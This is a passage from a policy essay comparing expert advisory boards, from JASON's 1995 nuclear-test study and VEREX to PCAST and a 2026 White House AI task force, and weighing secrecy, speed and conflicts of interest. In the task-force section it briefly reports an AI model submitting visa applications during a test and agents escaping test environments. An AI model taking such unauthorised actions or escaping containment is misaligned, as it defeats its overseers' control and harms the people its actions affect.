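| Small explosion | Up to 100 tons | A partial and possibly misleading guide to performance |
| Partial test of the primary | About 500 tons | Some value, but only if testing never stopped |
| Large test to certify a repair | Above about 10,000 tons | Possibly necessary after a very serious fault |

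The judgment on 500-ton tests mattered most for the Pentagon's proposal. Modern primaries contain a gas that undergoes fusion and "boosts" the explosion. A 500-ton test would show whether the gas ignites, and engineers could then estimate the full yield. But the main worry was about parts that workers would remake years later, perhaps by different methods. Tests in the 1990s could not show whether those parts would work, so the United States would have to keep testing indefinitely. That would turn a ban into a limit on the size of tests.

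Garwin added that a partial test might not be a good indicator. If ignition is less sensitive to defects than the full yield is, the test will miss some of them. If ignition is more sensitive, sound weapons will seem faulty, and engineers may start a redesign that needs even larger tests.

JASON preferred closer inspection of aging weapons, careful remanufacture, and simple ways to widen the margins, such as replacing the boost gas more often. It found that the United States could accept a permanent ban that included the usual clause allowing withdrawal for a supreme national interest.

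### How the summary became public

The members agreed on their conclusions by 16 July 1995. Over the next few weeks Drell briefed senior officials and the heads of the three weapons laboratories. They received copies of a four-page unclassified summary that the Energy Department had not yet cleared for release.

On 4 August the Senate debated whether to spend $50 million preparing for hydronuclear tests. Opponents quoted a 1994 JASON study that argued against such tests. Supporters replied with a draft of the new JASON study. Kyl and Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, where the test site is, both read out a passage that called very small nuclear explosions "of limited value" but subcritical experiments "useful". They took the comment about subcritical experiments as support for the spending. The next point in the summary was that nobody had made a persuasive case for hydronuclear tests as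 a check on margins.

According to the debate in the Congressional Record (1995), O'Leary called Senator James Exon, who was leading the opposition to the funding, because she was upset about the "slant" others were giving the study. She sent him the full summary, and he put it into the record that day. The public got the text 19 days after the group had agreed on it, and the department released it only because others had quoted it selectively.

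The summary did not settle the argument in the Senate, which kept the money. But on 11 August, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a "true zero yield" ban. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Clinton to Seek Lasting End to All Nuclear Tests* (1995) that he had rejected both the four-pound exemption and the 500-ton tests.

JASON's study may have influenced Clinton's decision through the laboratory directors, whom Drell had briefed. The written statement issued with Clinton (1995), *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, relied on assurances from those directors and the energy secretary. The remarks themselves did not mention JASON, although the timing suggests a link and a Los Angeles Times editorial counted the study as "powerful support" for the decision.

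The directors had other reasons to agree. Von Hippel, who joined the White House staff in 1993, found an official there enforcing a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons program. Each director had listed the investments his laboratory would need in order to support a test ban. Clinton had favored a ban since 1993, and in May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed to work for one by 1996. JASON probably made it easier to defend a decision Clinton already leaned toward, especially against the Pentagon's 500-ton proposal.

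### The National Academies' two reviews

In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. Opponents doubted that other countries would obey it and that American weapons would last without tests. The National Academy of Sciences then reviewed the technical questions in the dispute. Its 2002 report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, covered how to maintain weapons, how well monitors could detect tests, and what a country could gain from tests too small to detect. The work on monitoring was an important addition because JASON had not studied it in detail.

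The Academies did a second study after the Obama administration said it would return the treaty to the Senate. The Office of the Vice President and the White House science office requested the study, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Both studies had a classified part and a public report. The public reports gave outsiders much more of the reasoning than JASON's four pages had.

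They also took much longer to appear. The administration asked for the second study in 2009, and the Academies released it on 30 March 2012, according to Corden's article on the treaty. The research, writing and government classification review together took more than two years. The delay probably did little harm, because the treaty had already been on hold since 1999. JASON's advice would have been useless if it had taken as long, because Clinton decided less than four weeks after the group reached agreement.

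The 2012 committee found that the United States was better able to maintain its weapons without tests than the 2002 committee had expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that supports the treaty, summarized the conclusion as "no technical reason to resume nuclear testing".

Neither study led to ratification, and President George W. Bush did not ask the Senate to reconsider. Eleven days after the 2012 report came out, the conservative Heritage Foundation hosted three defense experts to discuss the remaining technical and strategic disputes. Robinson, Foster and Scheber (2012) set out their doubts in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*. The moderator of a discussion published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) still described an "ongoing debate" over ratification.

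The classified parts probably did not cause this. Ratification takes two thirds of the Senate, and better evidence about American warheads would not have changed the minds of the senators who thought other countries would cheat while the United States complied.

### VEREX, an open group on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons, has no verification system. Compliance is hard to check because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. In September 1991 the convention's members created a group, which became known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint only.

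Unlike the American panels, VEREX was open to every member state, but its participants were government delegates. An official of the US arms control agency led the American delegation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (1993).

VEREX met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993, for about two weeks each time. It worked in stages:

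1. Delegates identified 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance and declarations by governments to interviews and sampling inside laboratories.
2. They examined how each measure would work.
3. They evaluated the measures, including some in combination.
4. They wrote a summary and adopted the whole report by consensus.

The delegates concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) is 348 pages long and entirely public, so a government that disliked the result could check how the group had judged any measure. It had also already had a chance to object.

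VEREX did not say which measures a treaty should contain. Diplomats took up that question a year later at a special conference. The *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (BWC Special Conference, 1994) described the conference as the first opportunity to combine the findings with political considerations. The conference set up negotiations on a legally binding agreement and told the negotiators to consider the measures VEREX had evaluated. The mandate required the measures to be reliable, cost-effective and not discriminatory (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

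VEREX therefore directly shaped the start of the negotiations. But around 1999 negotiators were still working on the text and hoped to finish before a conference in 2001, according to *Article IX* by Kenyon, Pearson and Sims. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. Members were still discussing how to strengthen the convention in December 2025, as the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) shows.

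Openness gave VEREX wide support, but a group like it can use only what governments are willing to reveal. Members of the convention already had a voluntary exchange of information about their biological activities. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, counted 58 of more than 130 states that had taken part at least once by 1993, and only 12 that had taken part in all seven rounds. A country is even less likely to tell foreign delegates how it could hide a weapons program, or what its spies have learned about another country's program.

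### The AI commission that had to open its doors

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise it and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led the 15-member commission. Its reports had to be public but could include a classified annex.

The commission held no open meetings in its first year, according to EPIC, a privacy organization in Washington. EPIC asked for records in February 2019 and sued that September. It argued that the Freedom of Information Act required the commission to release its documents on request, and that the Federal Advisory Committee Act required it to hold open meetings.

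In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled for EPIC on the first claim, rejecting the government's argument that the commission was not an agency under the records law. EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019) quotes him comparing the government's invitation not to read that law literally to "a stranger offering candy to a child". The commission began releasing past records in January 2020.

The second claim was harder, because a body that counts as an agency might not also count as an advisory committee. In June 2020, McFadden held that both the records law and the advisory committee law applied to the commission. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), he compared the commission to Janus, the Roman god whose two faces look backward and forward, because the first law covers existing documents and the second covers future meetings. The commission had to meet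 in public because its members were not federal employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020).

The commission held its first public plenary on 20 July 2020, almost ten months after EPIC sued, and published its final report in March 2021. By then, Congress had written several of its recommendations into law. The rulings ended the commission's practice of closing every meeting, whatever its subject. They didn't require it to reveal secrets, because the law on open meetings lets officials close sessions that deal with classified matters.

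EPIC (2021) called the case a success when it settled, and the case did produce records and open meetings. It is much less clear whether openness improved the advice. By the summer of 2020 the commission had been at work for over a year, and its members had probably formed many of their views. A court case is too slow a remedy for a board that lasts only two or three years.

### The case for secrecy

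The best reason for a board to work in secret is access to classified facts. JASON could check the laboratories' claims against the record of particular weapons, and the Academies could consider classified methods of detecting tests. Without clearances, both would have had to either trust the laboratories or ignore them, which is a bad position for a board asked for a second opinion.

Secrecy also lets experts talk about weaknesses. A designer can admit to cleared colleagues that a deployed warhead has a thin margin, but if the designer said so in public, an enemy would learn which American weapon to doubt. The same goes for gaps in monitoring. Clinton admitted only in general terms that existing systems could not reliably detect very small tests.

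These benefits depend on whom the government clears. In the 1940s Groves used secrecy to win arguments against people who lacked the facts. In 1993 O'Leary's department did the opposite when it gave von Hippel, a known opponent of testing, a clearance for a single meeting. Drell's group included former weapons designers as well as academics, so a laboratory would have found it hard to mislead the group about how a primary works.

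A board that works in secret can still hear from outsiders. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sent a memorandum, *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994), to the participants in JASON's 1994 summer study. The group needed no clearances to submit its argument, but it couldn't see how the members judged it.

### The case for openness

People outside a board can correct its mistakes only if they can read its reasoning. Scientists exposed the 1946 board's mistake about denatured fuel within weeks of publication. The theory that a cavity could muffle a nuclear test, however, stayed secret for most of 1959, so it received no public criticism during that time.

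JASON's work shows the difference that publication makes. Its 1994 study of the program for maintaining weapons without tests was an unclassified 107-page report, so the activist Greg Mello could go through it in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers* (1995). He objected that the Energy Department had not asked JASON which projects were essential or worth their cost, and that Drell and others had close ties to the department. The first objection is serious, and readers can check it against the report. Readers of the four-page 1995 summary, however, could see the conclusions but very little of the evidence about individual weapons.

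This left the 1995 study open to attacks that nobody could settle in public. In September Reid told the Senate that the study was "political" and its conclusions "generally preordained". The Congressional Record shows that he also said, without naming anyone, that some members supported hydronuclear experiments and that others had used the study to misrepresent members' views. Garwin, who helped write the study, called it "by far the most exhaustive, independent look at the question thus far". Reid also had a stake, since the test site was in his state.

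Openness matters even more when foreign governments have to accept the result. The states that adopted the VEREX report could build on it because they had all seen the same text.

### Who checks the public version?

A public report with a classified annex seems to offer the benefits of both secret and public work, but only if the public text is faithful to the classified findings. The usual review before publication does not test for that, because reviewers look for secrets to remove and have no particular duty to ask whether the remaining text gives a fair impression.

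Suppose a classified annex estimates that inspectors would find 95% of very large hidden data centers but only 30% of medium-sized ones, and the public report states that "inspectors would find most large hidden data centers". That sentence is true, and a reviewer could pass it because it reveals nothing secret. But a legislator who reads it will probably think the inspections work better than they do.

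The main safeguard for JASON's study was that all 14 authors signed the summary, including the four from the laboratories, who knew the weapons well and could have objected. Their signatures are decent evidence against gross distortion, but weaker evidence about emphasis, because people often sign a compromise text they would not have written. Reid similarly said that a group sometimes reaches consensus only by being unclear.

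Nobody outside the group was well placed to compare the two versions before Clinton made his decision. The Energy Department had commissioned the study, controlled the release of the summary and owned the laboratories under discussion. In September, a month after the summary came out and several weeks after the decision, Reid was still waiting for the full report to be finished and published.

A convener could reduce the problem with little effort. Cleared reviewers who do not work for the convener could read both texts and certify that the annex contains nothing that would change a reader's view of the public conclusions. Their names should be public. The board could also mark where it has left something out, as Drell and colleagues once did when discussing boost gas. Members who disagree should be able to say so in the public part, even if they can give their reasons only in the annex.

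None of this would do much for a foreign government, which would still have to trust reviewers chosen by a rival.

### Other differences between the boards

Secrecy was only one of many things that set these boards apart:

| Board | Who asked for the advice | Who served | Who had to act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 1995 | The Energy Department | Academics and weapons specialists | The president, within weeks |
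| National Academies, 2002 and 2012 | The executive branch | Committees of outside experts | Two thirds of the Senate |
| VEREX, 1992–93 | The convention's members | Government delegates | The same governments, by negotiation |
| AI commission, 2018–21 | Congress | Mostly people from outside government | Congress and the president |

JASON and the Academies both had access to secrets and reached similar conclusions about American weapons, so other causes must explain why the results were so different. One possible cause, based on the last column, is that JASON's advice went to a president who already wanted a test ban and could use the advice at once, while the Academies' advice could succeed only by persuading senators who had several other objections.

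VEREX was slower than JASON, but its need for agreement among dozens of governments explains the difference at least as well as its openness does. It also dealt with a field where inspection is unusually difficult.

The AI commission comes closest to a fair test because its members and its question stayed the same when the court changed the rules. But it was nearer to its final report after the ruling, and the COVID-19 pandemic had changed how people held meetings. A better test would compare drafts and votes from the closed and open periods to see whether members argued differently once the public could watch.

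## How temporary boards differ from PCAST and other standing councils

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was temporary and closed in 2021, after giving Congress its final report. PCAST, the president's science council, is a standing body with no final report due. Every president since George H. W. Bush has set up a version of it by executive order, which needs no vote in Congress and which the next president can cancel.

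Orders, charters and calendars record what an advisory body is allowed to do and how fast it acted, but they are weak evidence of how good its advice was or whether anyone followed it.

### What PCAST's founding order allows

PCAST has a broader remit than the Board of Consultants, which had to answer one question about one technology. President Trump signed PCAST's current order, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January 2025. It allows up to 24 members, nearly all from outside the federal government. They advise the president on science, technology, education and innovation, and supply technical information on the economy, workers, national security "and other topics". Under two older laws, PCAST is also the government's advisory panel on high-performance computing and on nanotechnology.

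PCAST members receive travel expenses but no pay, so most keep their usual jobs. PCAST's executive order requires them to "meet regularly" but sets no number of meetings or deadline for reports. The Energy Department provides funding and administrative support. Federal agencies, but not companies, must provide technical information when the co-chairs ask for it, as far as the law permits.

PCAST's co-chairs may request clearances for its members and for people on its subcommittees and temporary groups, so the council can study classified matters. It still does much of its work in public because of the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), a notice required by the Act, announced a five-hour online meeting with a public livestream. Bureauify's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology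 Meeting* reposts a notice for another meeting that was only partly open.

One report gives a rough idea of the previous council's pace. Members discussed AI's role in research with President Biden in September 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research*. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) show that the council considered its report on the subject for approval on 23 April 2024, about seven months later. Some of the work may have started before September, and other reports may have taken more or less time.

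### Fourteen months without members

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) dates the first appointments to 25 March 2026, 426 days after the order. Until then, the standing council had a mandate but no members from outside government. In a letter about the 2026 budget, US Representative Valerie Foushee complained that the re-established council had not "undertaken any public efforts" to preserve American leadership in science.

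Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists the first 13:

- **Chips and computers:** Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Dell of Dell Technologies
- **Software and internet companies:** Sergey Brin, formerly president of Google's parent company, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle
- **Nuclear energy:** Jacob DeWitte of Oklo and Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems
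- **Investors and founders in other fields:** Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg
- **Universities:** the physicist John Martinis

The co-chairs were David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The White House said it would appoint more members soon.

Earlier councils had very different members. Of the 15 people who served on PCAST in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists, five ran research or technology at their companies, and only two were chief executives. The new members know how companies build chips and data centers, which a board on AI agreements would need to understand. But none of the 13 is a diplomat or an arms control specialist. An engineer who works on chips every day might also know more than a chief executive about hidden ways to use them.

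The current PCAST does not appear to have published a report. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) describes the council's job as advising on "strengthening American leadership in science and technology". A board with that goal could still study an international limit on AI, but its members would probably start by asking what the limit would cost American companies.

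### The committee that Nixon closed

The President's Science Advisory Committee, an earlier standing council, did much more work on arms control. President Eisenhower created it in November 1957, a few weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Its members were scientists who served part-time, and James Killian, the president's science adviser, led it.

When a question needed more time or different skills, Killian could appoint a temporary panel. The Bethe and Berkner panels on a nuclear test ban began this way. Killian could personally take their findings to the president. Bethe also sat on the standing committee, so he could keep advising the government after his panel had finished. The Board of Consultants had no standing committee to support it when Baruch took over its plan.

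The committee lost favor under President Nixon. Some members opposed his plans for missile defense. In 1970 Richard Garwin, who later helped write JASON's study of nuclear testing, testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that the administration supported. Garwin had led a confidential White House review of the project, and although he said he was speaking as a private citizen, many in the administration considered his testimony disloyal. In January 1973, soon after his re-election, Nixon abolished the committee along with the White House science office. Congress restored the office in 1976, but PCAST did not follow until 1990.

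Nixon probably had more than one reason, including a wish to reduce the White House staff. Still, the case shows a problem with any council that depends on one person's trust. Members who want the president to keep listening to them have a reason to keep quiet about a mistake. Members of a temporary board have less to lose by speaking up, because their board will close anyway.

Standing bodies have also been easy to remove more recently. In early 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Those dismissed included members of a cybersecurity board who were investigating Chinese-linked attacks on at least nine telecommunications companies. The department's AI safety board was on a list of committees to close, according to the Immigration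 Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

Congress created the National Science Board in 1950, but that did not stop the Trump administration from dismissing its members in 2026, shortly before a planned meeting. Members told reporters that they had been about to release a report on the United States losing scientific ground to China, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*.

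### An arms control board that studied AI

The State Department has had its own standing council for such questions, the International Security Advisory Board. In 2023 the board published a study of AI and arms control, requested by Bonnie Jenkins, the undersecretary responsible for arms control. Executive Gov, a news site on the US government, summarized the study's recommendations under seven headings, including nuclear weapons, supply chains and human rights.

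The board wanted intelligence agencies to use AI to detect nuclear weapons programs earlier. It asked the State Department to lead other countries in preparing for the misuse of AI in biotechnology, and to promote safeguards on gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. It also recommended a diplomatic strategy for beginning to draft a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Most of these recommendations concern how AI would affect existing arms control or how governments could use it to enforce agreements, rather than limits on AI training. But the board's members already worked on treaties and verification, so Jenkins's successors could have asked them about such limits without assembling a new group. It is unclear whether the board is still active.

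### Dates and working conditions compared

In the table below, the first six bodies are temporary and the last two are standing. The count starts when the convener announced or authorized each body. For the 1946 board, it starts with the appointment of Acheson's committee.

| Body | Convener | Size | Question | Work and access | Days to first meeting | Days to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
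| Board of Consultants, 1946 | US State Department | 5 | How to control atomic energy | Full-time, with nearly all US atomic secrets | 16 | 68 |
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | US and Soviet governments | Delegations from 8 countries | How to detect nuclear tests | Full-time, with data that governments chose to share | About 50 | About 100 |
| VEREX, 1991–93 | Members of the Biological Weapons Convention | Delegates from any member state | Which verification measures are possible | Two-week sessions, no shared secrets | About 180 | About 730 |
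| AI commission, 2018–21 | US Congress | 15 | AI and national security | Part-time, some classified work | About 210 | About 930 |
| UN advisory body on AI, 2023–24 | UN secretary-general | 39 | How to govern AI internationally | Part-time, public evidence | A few | About 330 |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | US president | 4 leaders and other senior officials | AI's risks and the government's role | Officials with other jobs, some with access to intelligence | 11 | Due after 120 to 131 |
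| JASON's testing study, 1995 | US Energy Department | 14 authors | Whether weapons need nuclear tests | Mostly a summer session, with weapons secrets | Group already existed | Conclusions within one summer |
| PCAST since 2025 | US president | 13 first appointees, up to 24 members | Any science or technology policy | Part-time and unpaid, clearances possible | 426 to first appointments | None yet |

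Whether a board is temporary is a poor guide to how fast it works. VEREX and the AI commission both took about two years or more, while JASON, a standing group that had existed for 35 years, reached its conclusions in a summer. The fast groups worked close to full-time on a narrow question tied to a pending decision, while the slow ones met only occasionally. VEREX also needed the agreement of dozens of governments.

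The table can't show which of these factors mattered most, because they tend to occur together. It also measures speed rather than accuracy, and the 1958 report, though produced quickly, was out of date within months.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Trump administration is now trying a temporary body together with a standing council. On 4 October 2026 the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Five days earlier, he had signed an order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

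Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs Trump's AI task force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In its report, the task force is to cover the risks and opportunities of AI and decide what the federal government is responsible for.

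The Force has no budget and no statutory powers (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It answers to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. That gives it access few advisory boards have, but it must borrow staff and legal powers from its members' agencies.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, adopted its charter and agreed to commission a report from PCAST. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists the three areas in which PCAST is to evaluate AI risk:

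1. cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
2. biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses
3. "model control and accountability"

Gold counts the 120 days from the charter's adoption, which would put the deadline on 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement would put it on 1 February. PCAST has to finish early enough for the Force to use its work. If the council took seven months again, its report would arrive in mid-May.

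Under the January 2025 order, PCAST would have ended on 23 January 2027, before either deadline. The president extended it by a further order in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

The Force has also started work unrelated to PCAST. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), Stan describes a working group under Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. It will deal with the one-page safety accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents to the government. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification. According to a White House account, participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

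By early December neither the Force nor PCAST appeared to have published any findings.

### Are international options part of the request?

None of PCAST's three areas mentions agreements with other countries. The request is for an evaluation of risk rather than an options assessment.

The third area, "model control", comes closest. PCAST might examine whether a company can contain a model or shut it down, and what records would prove it. An inspector under an international agreement could use some of the same records. But a study of how an American company controls its own model would not show a negotiator how to detect a hidden data center in another country.

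The Force's membership also suggests a focus on domestic policy, since the members Ruberry names do not include the secretary of state. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes the Force's purpose as ensuring American leadership in AI and protecting Americans' interests. International control might serve either aim, but nobody has asked PCAST to assess whether it would.

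PCAST's mandate is broad enough to cover that question. Under its founding order, the council responds to requests from the president or its own co-chairs, so they could add the question to the study without a new law. With the deadline in February, however, a late addition would probably get a few pages at the end.

### Who stands to gain from the advice?

Several PCAST members have a financial stake in the answers to AI governance questions. A limit on large training runs would reduce demand for chips from Nvidia and AMD and for servers from Dell. Meta and Google train large models themselves. R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026) points out that even some members from outside the AI industry have an interest, because Commonwealth Fusion Systems could benefit from data centers' demand for electricity. Martinis, the only academic, has a quantum computing company.

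Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) argues that corporate interests will shape the council's work. According to its survey, Sacks still had at least 449 AI investments, and Andreessen's firm had at least 125. It also notes that Huang urged lawmakers in December 2025 to oppose letting states regulate AI.

The Revolving Door Project's prediction that the council will not produce rigorous analysis is premature, because the members have not published anything yet. Some of their knowledge would be hard to find elsewhere. If an agreement depended on chips that report their own location or use, engineers at Nvidia and AMD would be among the best people to judge whether it could work. A board could question those engineers as witnesses without giving their chief executives a vote on whether to recommend the agreement.

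Sacks may have another conflict of interest. The White House named him co-chair of PCAST in March, and in October he was on the task force that commissioned its report. If he still holds both positions, he can help set the question, lead the people answering it and judge their answer. He could make sure the report is useful to the task force, but he is badly placed to tell its members that they asked the wrong question.

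The Force also has a conflict with the companies. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from test environments. A company might hesitate to report everything about an escape to Michael's system if another leader of the same task force could use the report against it.

The White House may also influence the evidence. CAISSI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI, is supposed to be independent, but in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The request makes CAISSI's test results less useful as a check on the White House, though it doesn't show that anyone has altered a result.

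If PCAST relied on CAISSI's tests, and the Force relied on PCAST, their three reports could agree only because a mistake or political pressure in CAISSI's testing had affected all of them.

Temporary boards are also open to political pressure, as the choice of members for the Climate Working Group shows. A convener who appoints a board to answer one question can pick people for the answer they will give, whereas someone who joined a standing council years earlier may have no settled view on that question. Having two or more officials with different aims appoint the members would offer some protection for both kinds of body.

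### Memory and access against focus and a deadline

The strongest practical reason to use a standing council is that it can start at once. Its members may already have clearances, staff and access to the president, and they may remember which ideas failed before. The Group of Scientific Experts used two decades of continuity to improve its seismic network, and JASON could recruit weapons designers into a group that already knew how to work together.

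PCAST has less of this continuity than its age suggests, because each new president can re-establish it with a new executive order and new members. Of the 13 members named in 2026, only Su and Dell had served before, Su under Biden and Dell under George W. Bush. If an earlier council had studied control of AI, most of the present members would know its work only from written records.

A temporary board can concentrate on one subject. Suppose that 15 council members each give two days a month to a four-month study. They work 120 days in total, but each has only eight days to learn the subject. Five members of a temporary board who work six days a week for 52 days put in about 225 days, or 45 each. The time each person has matters more than the total, because someone with eight days will have to trust whoever wrote the draft. The 1946 board needed about a month of study before its members agreed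 on the essentials of a plan.

A temporary US board of special government employees could work full-time for about half a year under their 130-day limit, longer than the 1946 board or the 1958 conference took.

A deadline helps only if it leaves enough time to answer the question. The Force's 120 days may be enough to collect what agencies and companies already know about AI risks. Gathering new evidence, such as by testing whether inspectors can find a disguised data center, would probably take longer.

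A temporary board seems a better choice than the present PCAST for assessing international AI options. The question is narrow enough for a small group but needs treaty specialists, inspectors and engineers whom PCAST does not have. A standing body is better suited to questions that recur every year, such as how quickly AI models are improving.

### A temporary panel under a standing council

Conveners can combine temporary boards with a standing council, as Killian did with the Bethe and Berkner panels. PCAST's founding order already allows the council to create "ad hoc groups, including technical advisory groups", and its co-chairs may request clearances for the people who join them.

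To assess options for international AI governance, the president could ask PCAST to form a group of eight or ten people who would work full-time for four months. They might include a former weapons inspector, a treaty lawyer, specialists on China and engineers who know how to measure chip use. The council could supply staff and help obtain information from agencies, and it would still be there to answer questions about the report after the group finished. This would be much faster than waiting for Congress to create a commission.

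The group's weak point is that it doesn't report directly to the president. Under the order, such groups give preliminary information to PCAST, which advises the president. Council members with AI investments could therefore soften or delay the findings. Killian had less reason to do so because he did not own a company that built bombs or seismometers.

The group's terms of reference could reduce this risk by requiring PCAST to pass on the full text unchanged, with any objections in a separate note. If the text contained classified information, the president could receive the classified version at the same time as PCAST, though neither rule would ensure that the president read it.

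Federal rules generally allow a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee to hold closed meetings, provided that the parent committee discusses the results itself and doesn't merely approve them. A cleared group could therefore study foreign data centers in secret and give PCAST an unclassified summary to debate in public. Outsiders would learn whether PCAST had changed the group's conclusions only if the group published its own summary first.

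## Statistical studies of which commissions change policy

Political scientists have compared dozens of American commissions to try to measure whether anyone acted on their reports. The president or Congress appoints these temporary boards of prominent people to study a problem.

The most thorough comparison is *The Impact of National Security Commissions* by the political scientist Jordan Tama (2011), which analyzed all 51 commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. A later version of the data, *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama, 2013), runs to January 2009. Tama also co-wrote a briefing on this research that is among the National Security Commission on AI's files that EPIC (2020) obtained.

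### How Tama measured influence

To be included, a panel had to be temporary and purely advisory, include at least one private citizen, and have a final report due within four years. These rules come from Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, a set of reviews of Tama's book with his reply. The rules exclude standing councils such as PCAST and groups of officials such as the Super Intelligence Force.

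Tama checked whether the government had fully or partly adopted each commission's main recommendations within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the terrorist attacks of 2001, scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

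Tama argued that the ratings would capture quiet changes inside agencies, which a count of adopted recommendations can miss. But some commissions had only two raters (the median was six), and some raters were judging their own work. Loch Johnson, a reviewer who had worked for the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence, objected that it scored lower (2.78) than the Bremer Commission on terrorism (3.08), even though the government had adopted none of Bremer's main recommendations a year and a half later.

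Johnson had a stake in the matter, but the gap is too small to mean much. If people rating the same commission typically differ from its average by one point, the average of six ratings has a standard error of about 0.4. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.6, twice the gap Johnson complained about. The scores are precise enough to distinguish the 9/11 Commission from the one on women in the armed forces, but not to rank the commissions in the middle.

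### What the influential commissions had in common

Tama predicted that commissions would have more influence if they followed a crisis, if the executive branch created them, or if they had a narrow mandate. Johnson judged that the evidence largely confirmed this. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that commissions the executive branch created in response to a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented on average. For commissions without a crisis, the government fully adopted around 31% of recommendations.

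Even the lower figure is better than the reputation of commissions suggests. The first group also had the advantage that the executive had created its commissions, so the gap of about 19 points isn't due to crisis alone. "Implemented" may also be a looser standard than "fully adopted".

Each feature has a plausible explanation and at least one prominent exception:

| Feature | Why it should help | A commission that didn't fit |
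|---|---|---|
| A crisis | Officials are under pressure to act but often disagree about what to do | The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had no single crisis behind it, but one defense bill contained 25 of its recommendations |
| Executive origin | The president can appoint members faster, and they tend to be less divided | Congress created the 9/11 Commission, which had the highest score |
| A narrow mandate | Members finish sooner and have fewer interests to satisfy | The 9/11 Commission also had a broad mandate |
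| A unanimous report | Agreement across parties is hard to dismiss | The Iraq Study Group agreed on a strategy in 2006, and President Bush rejected its main proposals |

Unanimity can't explain much by itself, because it is common. Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, reports that more than two thirds of the panels he studied issued unanimous final reports, and that agreement is not enough to change policy when there is no crisis. Unanimity also depends partly on the subject, since a question that ten commissioners can agree on may also be easier for Congress. Agreement can also weaken a report. Hagenstein (1977), in *Commissions and Public Land Policies*, warned that commissions often reach consensus by making "fuzzy recommendations" that are hard to turn into law.

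Tama also tested whether commissions with more expertise have more influence. According to the reviewers, political credibility mattered more. Duck of Minerva's *Too Soon for a Coronavirus Commission* summarizes the ideal membership as a few highly respected people who are not currently serving in government. This is a problem for a board on AI agreements, which needs engineers and inspectors to reach correct conclusions. In 1946 the State Department solved this problem by placing a working board under a committee of famous people.

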